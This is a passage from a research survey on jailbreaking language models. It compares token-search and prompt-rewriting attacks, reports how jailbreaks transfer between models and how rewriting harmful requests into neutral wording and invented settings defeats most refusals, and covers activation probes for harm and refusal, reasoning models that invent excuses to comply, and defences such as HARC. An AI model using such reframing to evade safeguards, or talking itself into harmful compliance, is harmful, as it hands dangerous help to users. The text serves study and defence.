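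In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found that searching over tokens jailbroke ten open models more often than rewriting prompts did. One might expect rewriting to do better, since a compliant answer is easy to describe. They limited how rare the pairs of neighbouring tokens in a prompt could be. Under that limit, greedy coordinate gradient, a search method, succeeded on average 24% of the time, and PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts, succeeded 13% of the time. A random search without gradients reached 82%, but it also wrapped each request in a template, so the search alone does not explain its lead. The rewriting model was Mixtral, which is now old, and a stronger writer might do considerably better. The limit was also lenient, since they set it to let through 99.9% of natural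 text, and a prompt can avoid rare pairs without making sense as a whole.

### Whether optimised text is a reframing

LARGO, a jailbreak method from 2025, uses gradients to produce fluent text, so gradient search is not limited to gibberish. But a fluent prompt is a reframing only if it keeps the original goal, and neither term of the objective measures whether it does. The target term depends only on the reply, and the penalty depends only on how predictable the prompt is.

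In one story from Graham and colleagues' story task, a hiker checks the forecast and packs extra water, and the search has to make it more likely that he reaches the summit injured rather than triumphant. The optimised sentence, which has him check the weather "yet chose unsuitable gear", reads almost normally and works by changing the facts of the story. In another story, economists judge a healthcare plan, and the search has to make "rash" more likely than "sound". It produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely by leading the model towards the word's medical meaning, so it no longer served as a judgement of the plan.

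A search for compliance could also succeed by drifting towards a request that the model has no reason to refuse. A judge that compares the answer with the original request would catch many such cases. Showing that the prompt itself is a reframing also requires checking whether it keeps the original goal, as *DARWIN* does.

Appending a nonsense string to an unchanged request is the reverse case. It leaves the goal intact but adds no role, reason or scenario that a reader could recognise, so it is a jailbreak without being a reframing attack. The garbled soil prompt is harder to classify because it still has its goal but has lost nearly all its presentation.

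### Access and transfer

Companies that offer a model only as a service usually withhold its weights, so an attacker cannot run a gradient search on it directly. The attacker can still rewrite a prompt using feedback, or optimise one on an open model and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed model.

Garbled prompts for harmless requests often work on other models too. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimised on Vicuna to a range of other models and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Gemini Pro answered 75 of the prompts faithfully, GPT-4 62 and Claude 3 Haiku 36. However, the search started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and where recognisable words survive, as in the soil prompt, another model may simply be responding to those words.

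Jailbreak strings transfer less reliably. Zou and colleagues had reported strings that worked across many models, including closed ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search and tested the strings they found on 13 open models. On three of them, the strings did not raise the rate of harmful answers. Strings optimised on the smaller of two Llama 2 chat models failed on the larger, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The most resistant open models had been trained on preferences between answers, as in the last stage of InstructGPT's training, as well as on example refusals.

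The direction of transfer also matters. In a family of models that differ only in size, Melamed and colleagues found that prompts transferred well from larger models to smaller ones and worse the other way. But the larger model is not always the better source. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 10,000 strings on each of four models. Strings from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked better on a Qwen model with 3 billion than the Qwen strings did on the Llama model. The Llama model was harder to jailbreak, so strings that succeeded on it had already overcome stronger resistance. Ball and colleagues also found that, within one model, the similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a string optimised for one also worked on the other.

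In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) went beyond nonsense strings and applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sent the resulting prompts to 20 open models, collecting ten responses to each prompt. They measured the models' similarity by checking whether two models' activations grouped the same harmless prompts together. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. An attacker therefore has better prospects after practising on a model similar to the target, but a developer can't rely on having an unusual model for protection.

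## Refusals that depend on wording rather than purpose

An automated search can find a framing that works without explaining why it works. One explanation points to the examples from which models learn to refuse. It has three premises:

1. Safety data state harmful goals in overt language.
2. A model can fit such data by learning the language instead of the purpose.
3. A reframing attack removes the language and keeps the purpose.

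If all three are true, the model does not refuse, even though the request is as harmful as before. The argument is about goal-keyed safety training, in which refusals depend on signs of a harmful goal in the request. Rewording the request can remove those signs without changing the goal.

### Overt language in safety datasets

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. They listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the combined text, leaving out function words and common instructions such as "write". Many of the entries were triggering cues, which are words or phrases with overtly harmful connotations that tend to set off a refusal. Some cues, such as "steal", have these connotations almost anywhere, while others depend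 on context. For example, "without getting caught" contains no alarming word, but it signals evasion after a request for help with a crime.

AdvBench also contains many near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to represent each request's meaning as a list of numbers, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the 520 requests had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in the mathematics sample it was measured against. Repetition distorts safety scores because a model that refuses one request gets credit again for each near-copy.

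Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely announce their intentions so openly. They support this with security literature rather than a sample of real attacks. They also don't report what share of the requests in their lists contains a cue. The larger gap is that both collections are tests, while the first premise is about training data, which most large developers keep private. Some open training data fit the premise. In the safety examples that Xue and colleagues used, GPT-4o could usually remove the harmful intent by editing a few words.

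### What a model learns from such data

Xue and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the second premise. As described earlier, their fine-tuned model kept refusing the edited requests. They also varied the harmless examples in the training data. When these were about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, a version of Llama 3 learned to refuse nearly all harmful requests. But it also refused 96% of the school mathematics problems, which shows that it had not learned to identify harmful purposes.

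They then replaced the general instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, so that the two sets shared topics and phrasing. Refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious fell from nearly 100% to 59%, which is still high. However, the share of harmful requests that the model answered in one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. All these rates come from keyword matching. The results suggest that what a model learns from a harmful example depends heavily on the harmless examples alongside it in the training data.

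The wording of the refusals used in training also affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests with different answers. When each answer combined a stock refusal sentence with a reason, the model answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. It answered 71% when trained on the reason alone, and 80% when trained on reasons that named the specific harmful act. In all three cases, it answered between 2% and 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

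Removing the stock sentence made the model less dependent on surface cues but hardly changed its resistance to jailbreaks. On average across four benchmarks, jailbreaks succeeded 21% of the time with the sentence and 20% without it. If dependence on such cues were the main weakness, resistance should have improved more. However, the training used only 256 safety examples, and the benchmarks mix several kinds of attack.

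A similar shortcut appears in guard models, which are classifiers that label requests or answers as harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited two open training sets for such models. Among responses to harmful prompts, one set had no refusals labeled harmful, and the other had that label on 0.58% of refusals. Such data contains almost no evidence that an answer can open with a refusal and still be harmful. All seven guard models in the study sometimes changed their label for a harmful answer to "unharmful" when it opened with a refusal phrase.

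### How much single words matter

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how individual words affect refusals in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they added one alarming but unrelated word to harmful requests that the models had tended to answer, refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They asked one of the models in a separate chat to point out the word that didn't belong, and it usually could.

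They also made the opposite change, replacing the word most responsible for a refusal with a synonym that had no harmful associations. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points on harmless requests and 8 to 23 points on harmful ones. Replacing an unimportant word in the harmless requests changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, however, no word without harmful associations kept the meaning. This limit matters for the third premise because some goals are hard to state without overt language, so an attacker has to describe them indirectly or change the scenario.

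The eight models reacted to partly different words, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them. This would make sense if each model had learned its cues from its own data and the datasets overlapped. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so they can't say where the sensitivity comes from. Models could also pick up some of it in pre-training, where alarming words often appear in alarming contexts.

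*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides the main evidence against the second premise. In its tests, one small model refused every AdvBench request it received, with or without trigger words, and another refused 66% of requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. These models therefore did not depend on a short list of words. But the requests still stated their goals plainly, so the models may have responded to the goal itself or to the many other phrases people use to express harmful goals. The evidence best supports a moderate version of the premise, in which wording changes the chance of refusal and sometimes decides it, but models also respond to what a request asks for.

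### Rewriting the requests

*Intent Laundering* tests the third premise on ten models. Golchin and Wetter first removed near-duplicates, which left 207 requests from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench. They added 288 from StrongREJECT, the collection published with the grading instructions described earlier, after excluding 25 that came from AdvBench. They then told GPT-5.1 to rewrite each request in neutral or descriptive language and move it into an invented setting, while preserving its goal and details.

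GPT-5.1 also graded the answers on two five-point scales, in separate calls. The safety scale measured how harmful an answer was relative to the original goal. The practicality scale measured how well its details would carry over from the invented setting to the real world. An attack counted as successful only if the answer got one of the three most serious grades on both scales. The original requests had no invented setting, so only the safety scale applied to them.

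The table gives the attack success rate for the original requests and after one rewriting.

| Model | AdvBench: original | AdvBench: rewritten | HarmBench: original | HarmBench: rewritten | StrongREJECT: original | StrongREJECT: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% | 0.35% | 86.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% | 1.04% | 73.96% |
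| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% | 20.49% | 93.40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% | 0.00% | 84.03% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14% | 91.79% | 14.00% | 80.50% | 1.74% | 93.06% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97% | 89.37% | 5.00% | 79.50% | 0.35% | 91.67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.35% | 92.27% | 21.50% | 81.00% | 8.68% | 96.53% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48% | 86.96% | 4.00% | 70.50% | 1.39% | 84.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.48% | 85.02% | 4.50% | 78.50% | 0.69% | 83.68% |
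| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00% | 95.65% | 0.50% | 83.00% | 0.69% | 94.10% |
| **Mean** | **3.86%** | **87.54%** | **10.55%** | **79.10%** | **3.54%** | **88.06%** |

Models that rarely answered the original harmful requests did not necessarily refuse the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, GPT-4o had one of the two lowest answer rates before rewriting and the highest after it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original AdvBench requests but nearly all the rewritten ones. Golchin and Wetter conclude that these datasets mostly measure how models react to triggering cues, so they make the models look safer than they are. When they let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts, every model's answer rate reached at least 90%, though some of the increase came from having more tries.

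The practicality scale had almost no effect on the results. On AdvBench, 88.16% of the first-round answers were unsafe and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical. The invented setting rarely made an answer look unusable to the judge, GPT-5.1, but the answers may still have been wrong because it graded them without checking the facts. Wu and colleagues found that a chat-model judge accepted nearly all of a set of deliberately flawed answers, so a practicality score close to 100% deserves some suspicion.

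### One model as writer and judge

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, so if it overlooked a change of goal while rewriting, it might overlook it again while judging. Golchin and Wetter reduced this risk by giving the judge a description of the original harmful goal, written by GPT-4o, and telling it to grade answers as safer if they missed that goal. But they do not report the separate comparison of rewritten and original requests that *DARWIN* requires.

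Three human experts rated 100 randomly chosen responses. GPT-5.1, the judge, agreed with their majority verdict on 90% of responses for safety and 94% for practicality, while the experts agreed with each other on 82% and 77% on average. High agreement is easy to reach when most responses belong in the same category, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises the exceptions. But if it was wrong on about 10% of responses, the measured success rates could be off by about 10 points, and a true rate of 4% could not be measured as 88%.

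Stricter judging can reduce success rates by much more than that. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five models from different companies review every success that a first automated scorer had flagged, and kept only those that at least four of them confirmed. In the campaign with the most rejections, only 15.5% of the flagged successes met that standard. If the same share of successes on the rewritten AdvBench requests met it, the success rate would still be 13.6%, about 3.5 times the unadjusted rate for the originals. Golchin and Wetter's finding that rewriting raises the success rate is therefore much more certain than the size of the increase.

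### Wording or setting

Golchin and Wetter changed the wording and the setting together, testing only overt wording in a real setting and neutral wording in an invented one. To separate the two effects, they would also have needed to test overt wording in an invented setting and neutral wording in a real one. Their claim that the cues drive the refusals is partly a matter of definition, because they also count real people and institutions as possible cues, so changing the setting can itself remove cues. But this broad definition makes it harder to tell from the experiment whether a model reacts to words or to the situation they describe.

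Other studies give some idea of the missing combinations. Zhang and colleagues kept the setting and changed one word, which lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. Rewriting raised mean attack success by far more, 69 to 85 points, but it was also a far larger edit, and Zhang and colleagues counted refusals instead of harmful answers. In a model with cues as broad as those Xue and colleagues found, neutral wording would often fail unless the topic or setting changed too.

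Franco tested overt wording in new settings, using six fixed templates on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some templates disguised the text of the request, while others placed it in a role-play or an encyclopedia article. Together they succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A new setting from a familiar template therefore achieves little by itself, perhaps because developers have trained against those templates. A setting written for the particular request might work better. These studies suggest that the large increase in *Intent Laundering* requires changing both the wording and the setting, but nobody has measured how much each change contributes.

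### What the result implies about private training data

Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private safety data probably contain the same kinds of cue. They designed their method by studying public datasets, but it worked on every model they tried, including closed ones. They add that these models had appeared reasonably safe in developers' internal evaluations, as they had on the public datasets.

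The inference is plausible but indirect. Private data could contain many neutrally worded requests but few in invented settings, and the rewritten requests would still succeed. Developers may also have trained on AdvBench or similar requests, which would lower the scores on the originals without revealing much about the rest of their data. Or the models may recognise the harm but have learned to give the fictional setting too much weight. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need the private data or a model they had trained on data with known wording.

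### Newer models

The ten models include Gemini 3 Pro and GLM 5.1, but several others are much older, and none is among the strongest today. Franco tested newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals. In one attack, another model reframed each request once with a persuasion technique, without feedback from the target. This succeeded on 3.00% of the goals against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1. Another attack, which used the target's responses to search for a successful prompt, succeeded on 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75%, respectively.

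These rates are far below those in *Intent Laundering*, but they are only loosely comparable because a persuasive reframing may leave the triggering cues in place and the five-model panel was stricter than a single judge. A newer model is not necessarily better at resisting reframed requests. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, especially on requests for psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1.

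Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested sensitivity to wording more directly in *OpenSafeIntent*. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, and four paraphrases of each ambiguous version. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning often moved a model from a safe answer to an unsafe one. The models were most consistent on requests for plans and procedures, where the risk is explicit, and less consistent on requests for explanations or troubleshooting. This fits the idea that models respond to overt signs of danger. However, explanations may also be harder to judge, because a general account can reveal a useful mechanism without giving instructions.

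### Two earlier explanations

The argument from wording is a special case of an older explanation, mismatched generalisation, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* as one of two ways in which safety training fails. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and follow kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* lists replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example. On this account, a reframing works because it moves a request away from the refused training examples while the model can still understand it.

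The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. *Jailbroken* traces the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, which can be written in simplified form as

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(\text{pre-training text})]$$

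Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the same model before reinforcement learning. The KL term measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight these two terms.

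A simple case shows how framing could matter even if the reward model always recognises the harm. Leave out the last term, and suppose that the only possible answers are to refuse or to comply. A model that fits the objective perfectly then has

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{refuse})}{\pi_\theta(\text{comply})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}{\pi_0(\text{comply})}\times e^{(r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{comply}})/\beta}$$

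As an example with invented numbers, suppose that refusing earns $4\beta$ more reward than complying, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 55. If the starting odds of refusing a plain request are 1 to 5, the trained model refuses 92% of the time. If another framing makes refusal a very unusual continuation, with starting odds of 1 to 500, the same reward difference gives a refusal rate of only 10%.

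The two accounts imply different things about reframing. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a neutral rewording should weaken refusals even if it gives the model no extra reason to help, and training on reframed requests should fix the problem for similar framings. If competing objectives are the cause, a strong enough framing should get the model to comply even when the request keeps its overt wording. Training on more examples would then help only if it also changed the balance between the objectives.

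Zhang and colleagues' synonym experiment fits the first account, since a synonym adds no reason to comply. A 2023 result from Wei and colleagues fits it too. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role-play, refused all of their role-play attacks, but other attacks still worked. It also refused a harmless request in the same role-play, so the training had protected it partly by teaching it to reject the framing itself.

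The evidence for competing objectives is more mixed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats claims of a research or educational purpose as an example of competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. But when Zhang and colleagues added single words suggesting education, authorisation or fiction to requests, refusals did not fall. This counts only slightly against the account, since one word is a weak substitute for a full scenario. Words naming a literary style lowered refusals of harmful requests by about 19 points, even though the requests kept their overt wording. Removing cues can't explain that result, but an unfamiliar kind of request or a stronger pull to follow the style instruction could.

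Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their support for both accounts is indirect. They argue that larger models alone would solve neither problem, because scale doesn't remove the conflict between objectives, and a more capable model understands more kinds of disguised request that safety training would have to cover. Both accounts can be true at once, and most reframing attacks combine unfamiliar wording with a reason to help. One way to tell the accounts apart is to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep substantial information about harmfulness even in contexts where that information leads to refusal less reliably.

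## Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a reframed request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. In the second case, teaching it to recognise more disguised requests would not help much. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have looked for traces of harm and refusal in the activations of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

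### Directions in activations

To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers record the activations at one layer and one token position for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

The denominator is the length of the difference, so $v$ always has length 1.

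Suppose a layer has only two activations per token instead of several thousand, and these average $(4,5)$ for harmful prompts and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the direction is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A new prompt with activations $(3,2)$ scores $0.6\times3+0.8\times2=3.4$ along this direction. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new prompt is closer to the harmless average.

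Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Adding $2v$ to the new prompt's activations gives $(4.2,\,3.6)$ and raises the score to 5.4. If the model then starts to refuse, the direction influences refusals rather than just correlating with them.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction from chat models' activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal now appears to involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals, some on safety grounds and others because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. The directions differed, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off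 between refusal and over-refusal.

A direction found by subtracting the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful prompts and answers most harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused prompts with answered ones, but its direction is ambiguous for the same reason.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe on activations from Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries earlier text forward in a running summary, whereas most language models look back at earlier tokens directly. In a test that matched harmful and harmless prompts for sentence structure and wording, the probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random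 harmless one 99% of the time. A classifier that used only surface features did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The probe was therefore detecting more than the form of the sentence. But each prompt named a harmful or harmless action, so the test doesn't show that the probe would detect the same goal described in neutral language.

A probe can also learn the wrong feature. An early version of Bosco and Srinivasan's probe flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed in a jailbreak template. After they added such prompts to the training data as harmless examples, the probe flagged none of them.

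An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Falcon-Mamba, harm was also easy to read from an internal quantity that controls how much each token adds to the running summary. When Bosco and Srinivasan held this quantity constant, the model's refusals did not change.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations at the last token of the message with those at the last added token. They were most interested in the model's mistakes, because in those cases it refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

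At the end of the message, the model's activations for harmful requests it went on to answer resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the added tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The activations tracked harmfulness at the end of the message and the model's coming decision at the end of the added tokens. In Llama 2, the directions computed at these two positions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

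Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a test to separate the two. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether an instruction could cause harm. For an instruction to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful instruction, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No".

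A reader commenting on the online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words typical of refusals, without necessarily making it decline. The objection therefore counts more against the name "refusal direction" than against the finding that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately. The harmfulness direction also makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests, so it can't simply be a push towards agreement.

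For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some attacks. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal as a detector. It identified 75% of persuasion prompts on a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier built to detect harmful content. The harm signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions.

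### How three attacks differ inside the model

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed the two signals through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Their directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. At layer 27, they measured both signals for successful prompts from three attacks, and again over the first 32 tokens of the answers.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
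|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (gives the model a persona) | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | Low | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Low | Low | Both moderate |

Only DAN clearly matches the idea that the model recognises harm but doesn't move towards refusal before the answer starts. PAIR, the standard example of a reframing attack, lowers the harm signal, as the wording-based explanation would predict. Its refusal signal is high, which is puzzling because the model complied anyway. Evidently, a high score on the refusal direction at one late layer is not enough to produce a refusal.

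In the weighing model of compliance, DAN looks like a case of giving harm too little weight, and PAIR like a case of underestimating it.

However, the harm direction may partly measure overt wording. Chua and colleagues computed it from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, and AdvBench is full of triggering cues. PAIR's low score could therefore mean only that the rewriting had removed those cues.

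The high harm signal during the answer is less surprising, because by then the model is processing harmful text it has written. It does show that the model can keep writing such text despite the signal.

Hoffend (2025), a student researcher, reports a related pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. A signal meant to track harmful intent fell by 51% between its peak and the last layer for jailbreak prompts, but by only 6% to 13% for plain harmful ones. Late layers may be overriding an earlier recognition of harm, or the signal may be measuring the jailbreak text itself. In the published jailbreak example, the two prompts compared ask the same question with and without that text. Hoffend points out that the study lacks harmless prompts in jailbreak-like formatting, which would help distinguish these explanations.

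### Predicting success across 35 attack methods

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a probe that predicts success for some of them should also work for others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on five open models to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. Half the examples in each dataset were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

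When tested only on methods from the training data, the probes were over 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. On four models, average accuracy on the omitted attack was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and type of probe. On the fifth, a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, it was 74% to 79%.

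Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They acknowledge that a shared feature could exist in a form their probes cannot detect. Training on nine or ten attack methods may also make a probe more likely to learn the quirks of each.

The result is compatible with a harm signal common to all these attacks. Every request in the dataset was harmful, so a signal present in all of them could not predict which attempts succeed. The study is evidence against a single explanation of success, as are the different patterns for DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack. A developer who fixes the link between recognising harm and refusing may stop persona attacks but still miss attacks that hide the harm.

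The probes also captured something that affects behavior. Kirch and colleagues used them to adjust the activations of all five models during plain harmful requests. The best adjustment cut average compliance from 21.0% to 4.8%, compared with 11.8% after a short round of safety fine-tuning. They did not test the adjustment against jailbreaks.

### Reasons that the user never gave

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can show a conflict between avoiding harm and complying with the request. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, code or similar problems. The original models answered fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests, while the reasoning versions answered 60% to 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it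 was the same for both.

In 20% to 60% of these failures, the model's reasoning contained an excuse for complying. For example, given a request about payment fraud, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Nothing in the request suggested this, so the model had in effect done the reframing on its own.

In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the models also described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When asked directly, they could still recognise harm, classifying 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

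Yong and Bach then examined one 7-billion-parameter model. They computed a direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, and scored the model on both before and after each excuse. On average, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, the compliance score changed by −0.2 and the harm score by +0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction after an excuse brought back refusals.

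The model first registers the harm, but the excuse then lowers its estimate of how harmful the request is. Restoring that estimate restores the refusal, at least when the increase is large enough, so the link from harm to refusal still works. This is therefore only partly a case of recognising harm without refusing.

A small change to the training data largely prevented these failures. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained an excuse, but the model had become less compliant overall and refused anyway. The harmful requests were stated plainly, so the result doesn't show that 50 examples would protect a model from a user who supplies the excuse.

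### Training the two signals together

If a model registers harm but fails to refuse, one remedy is to tie the two signals together. *HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that attempts this. For a harmful prompt, part of its loss is

$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target. Suppose that $m=0.5$ and that a prompt scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal. The loss is $0+0.4$, so training raises the refusal score and leaves the harm score alone. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive score. The method applies the same terms to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and further terms train explicit refusals and keep answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

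No term in this formula links one score to the other. Chua and colleagues say the coupling arises indirectly during training, and the two directions did become more alike in the layers they trained. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows attack success rates, except in the last column, which shows refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful.

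| Model | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested fiction | CodeAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
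| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning provides much of the protection, and on Llama it did slightly better than HARC against PAIR. HARC's clearest advantage is that it avoids the rise in over-refusal. On a second over-refusal test, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% on Qwen.

CodeAttack barely activates either direction, so the method has little to strengthen. The main results also omit DAN, the attack that best fits the theory behind HARC. Chua and colleagues did not test gradient or adaptive attacks. They found that someone with access to the weights can undo the protection with modest fine-tuning.

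### A gate on the harm signal

Bosco and Srinivasan leave the weights unchanged. Their gate uses a probe to check each prompt once for harm. If the probe flags the prompt, the gate adds the refusal direction to the model's activations throughout the answer. Otherwise the model runs as usual. The table shows attack success rates without and with the gate.

| Model | Fiction: no gate | Fiction: gate | Role-play: no gate | Role-play: gate |
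|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 56.0% | 4.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 87.0% | 16.5% | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.5% | 81.5% | 63.5% | 78.0% |

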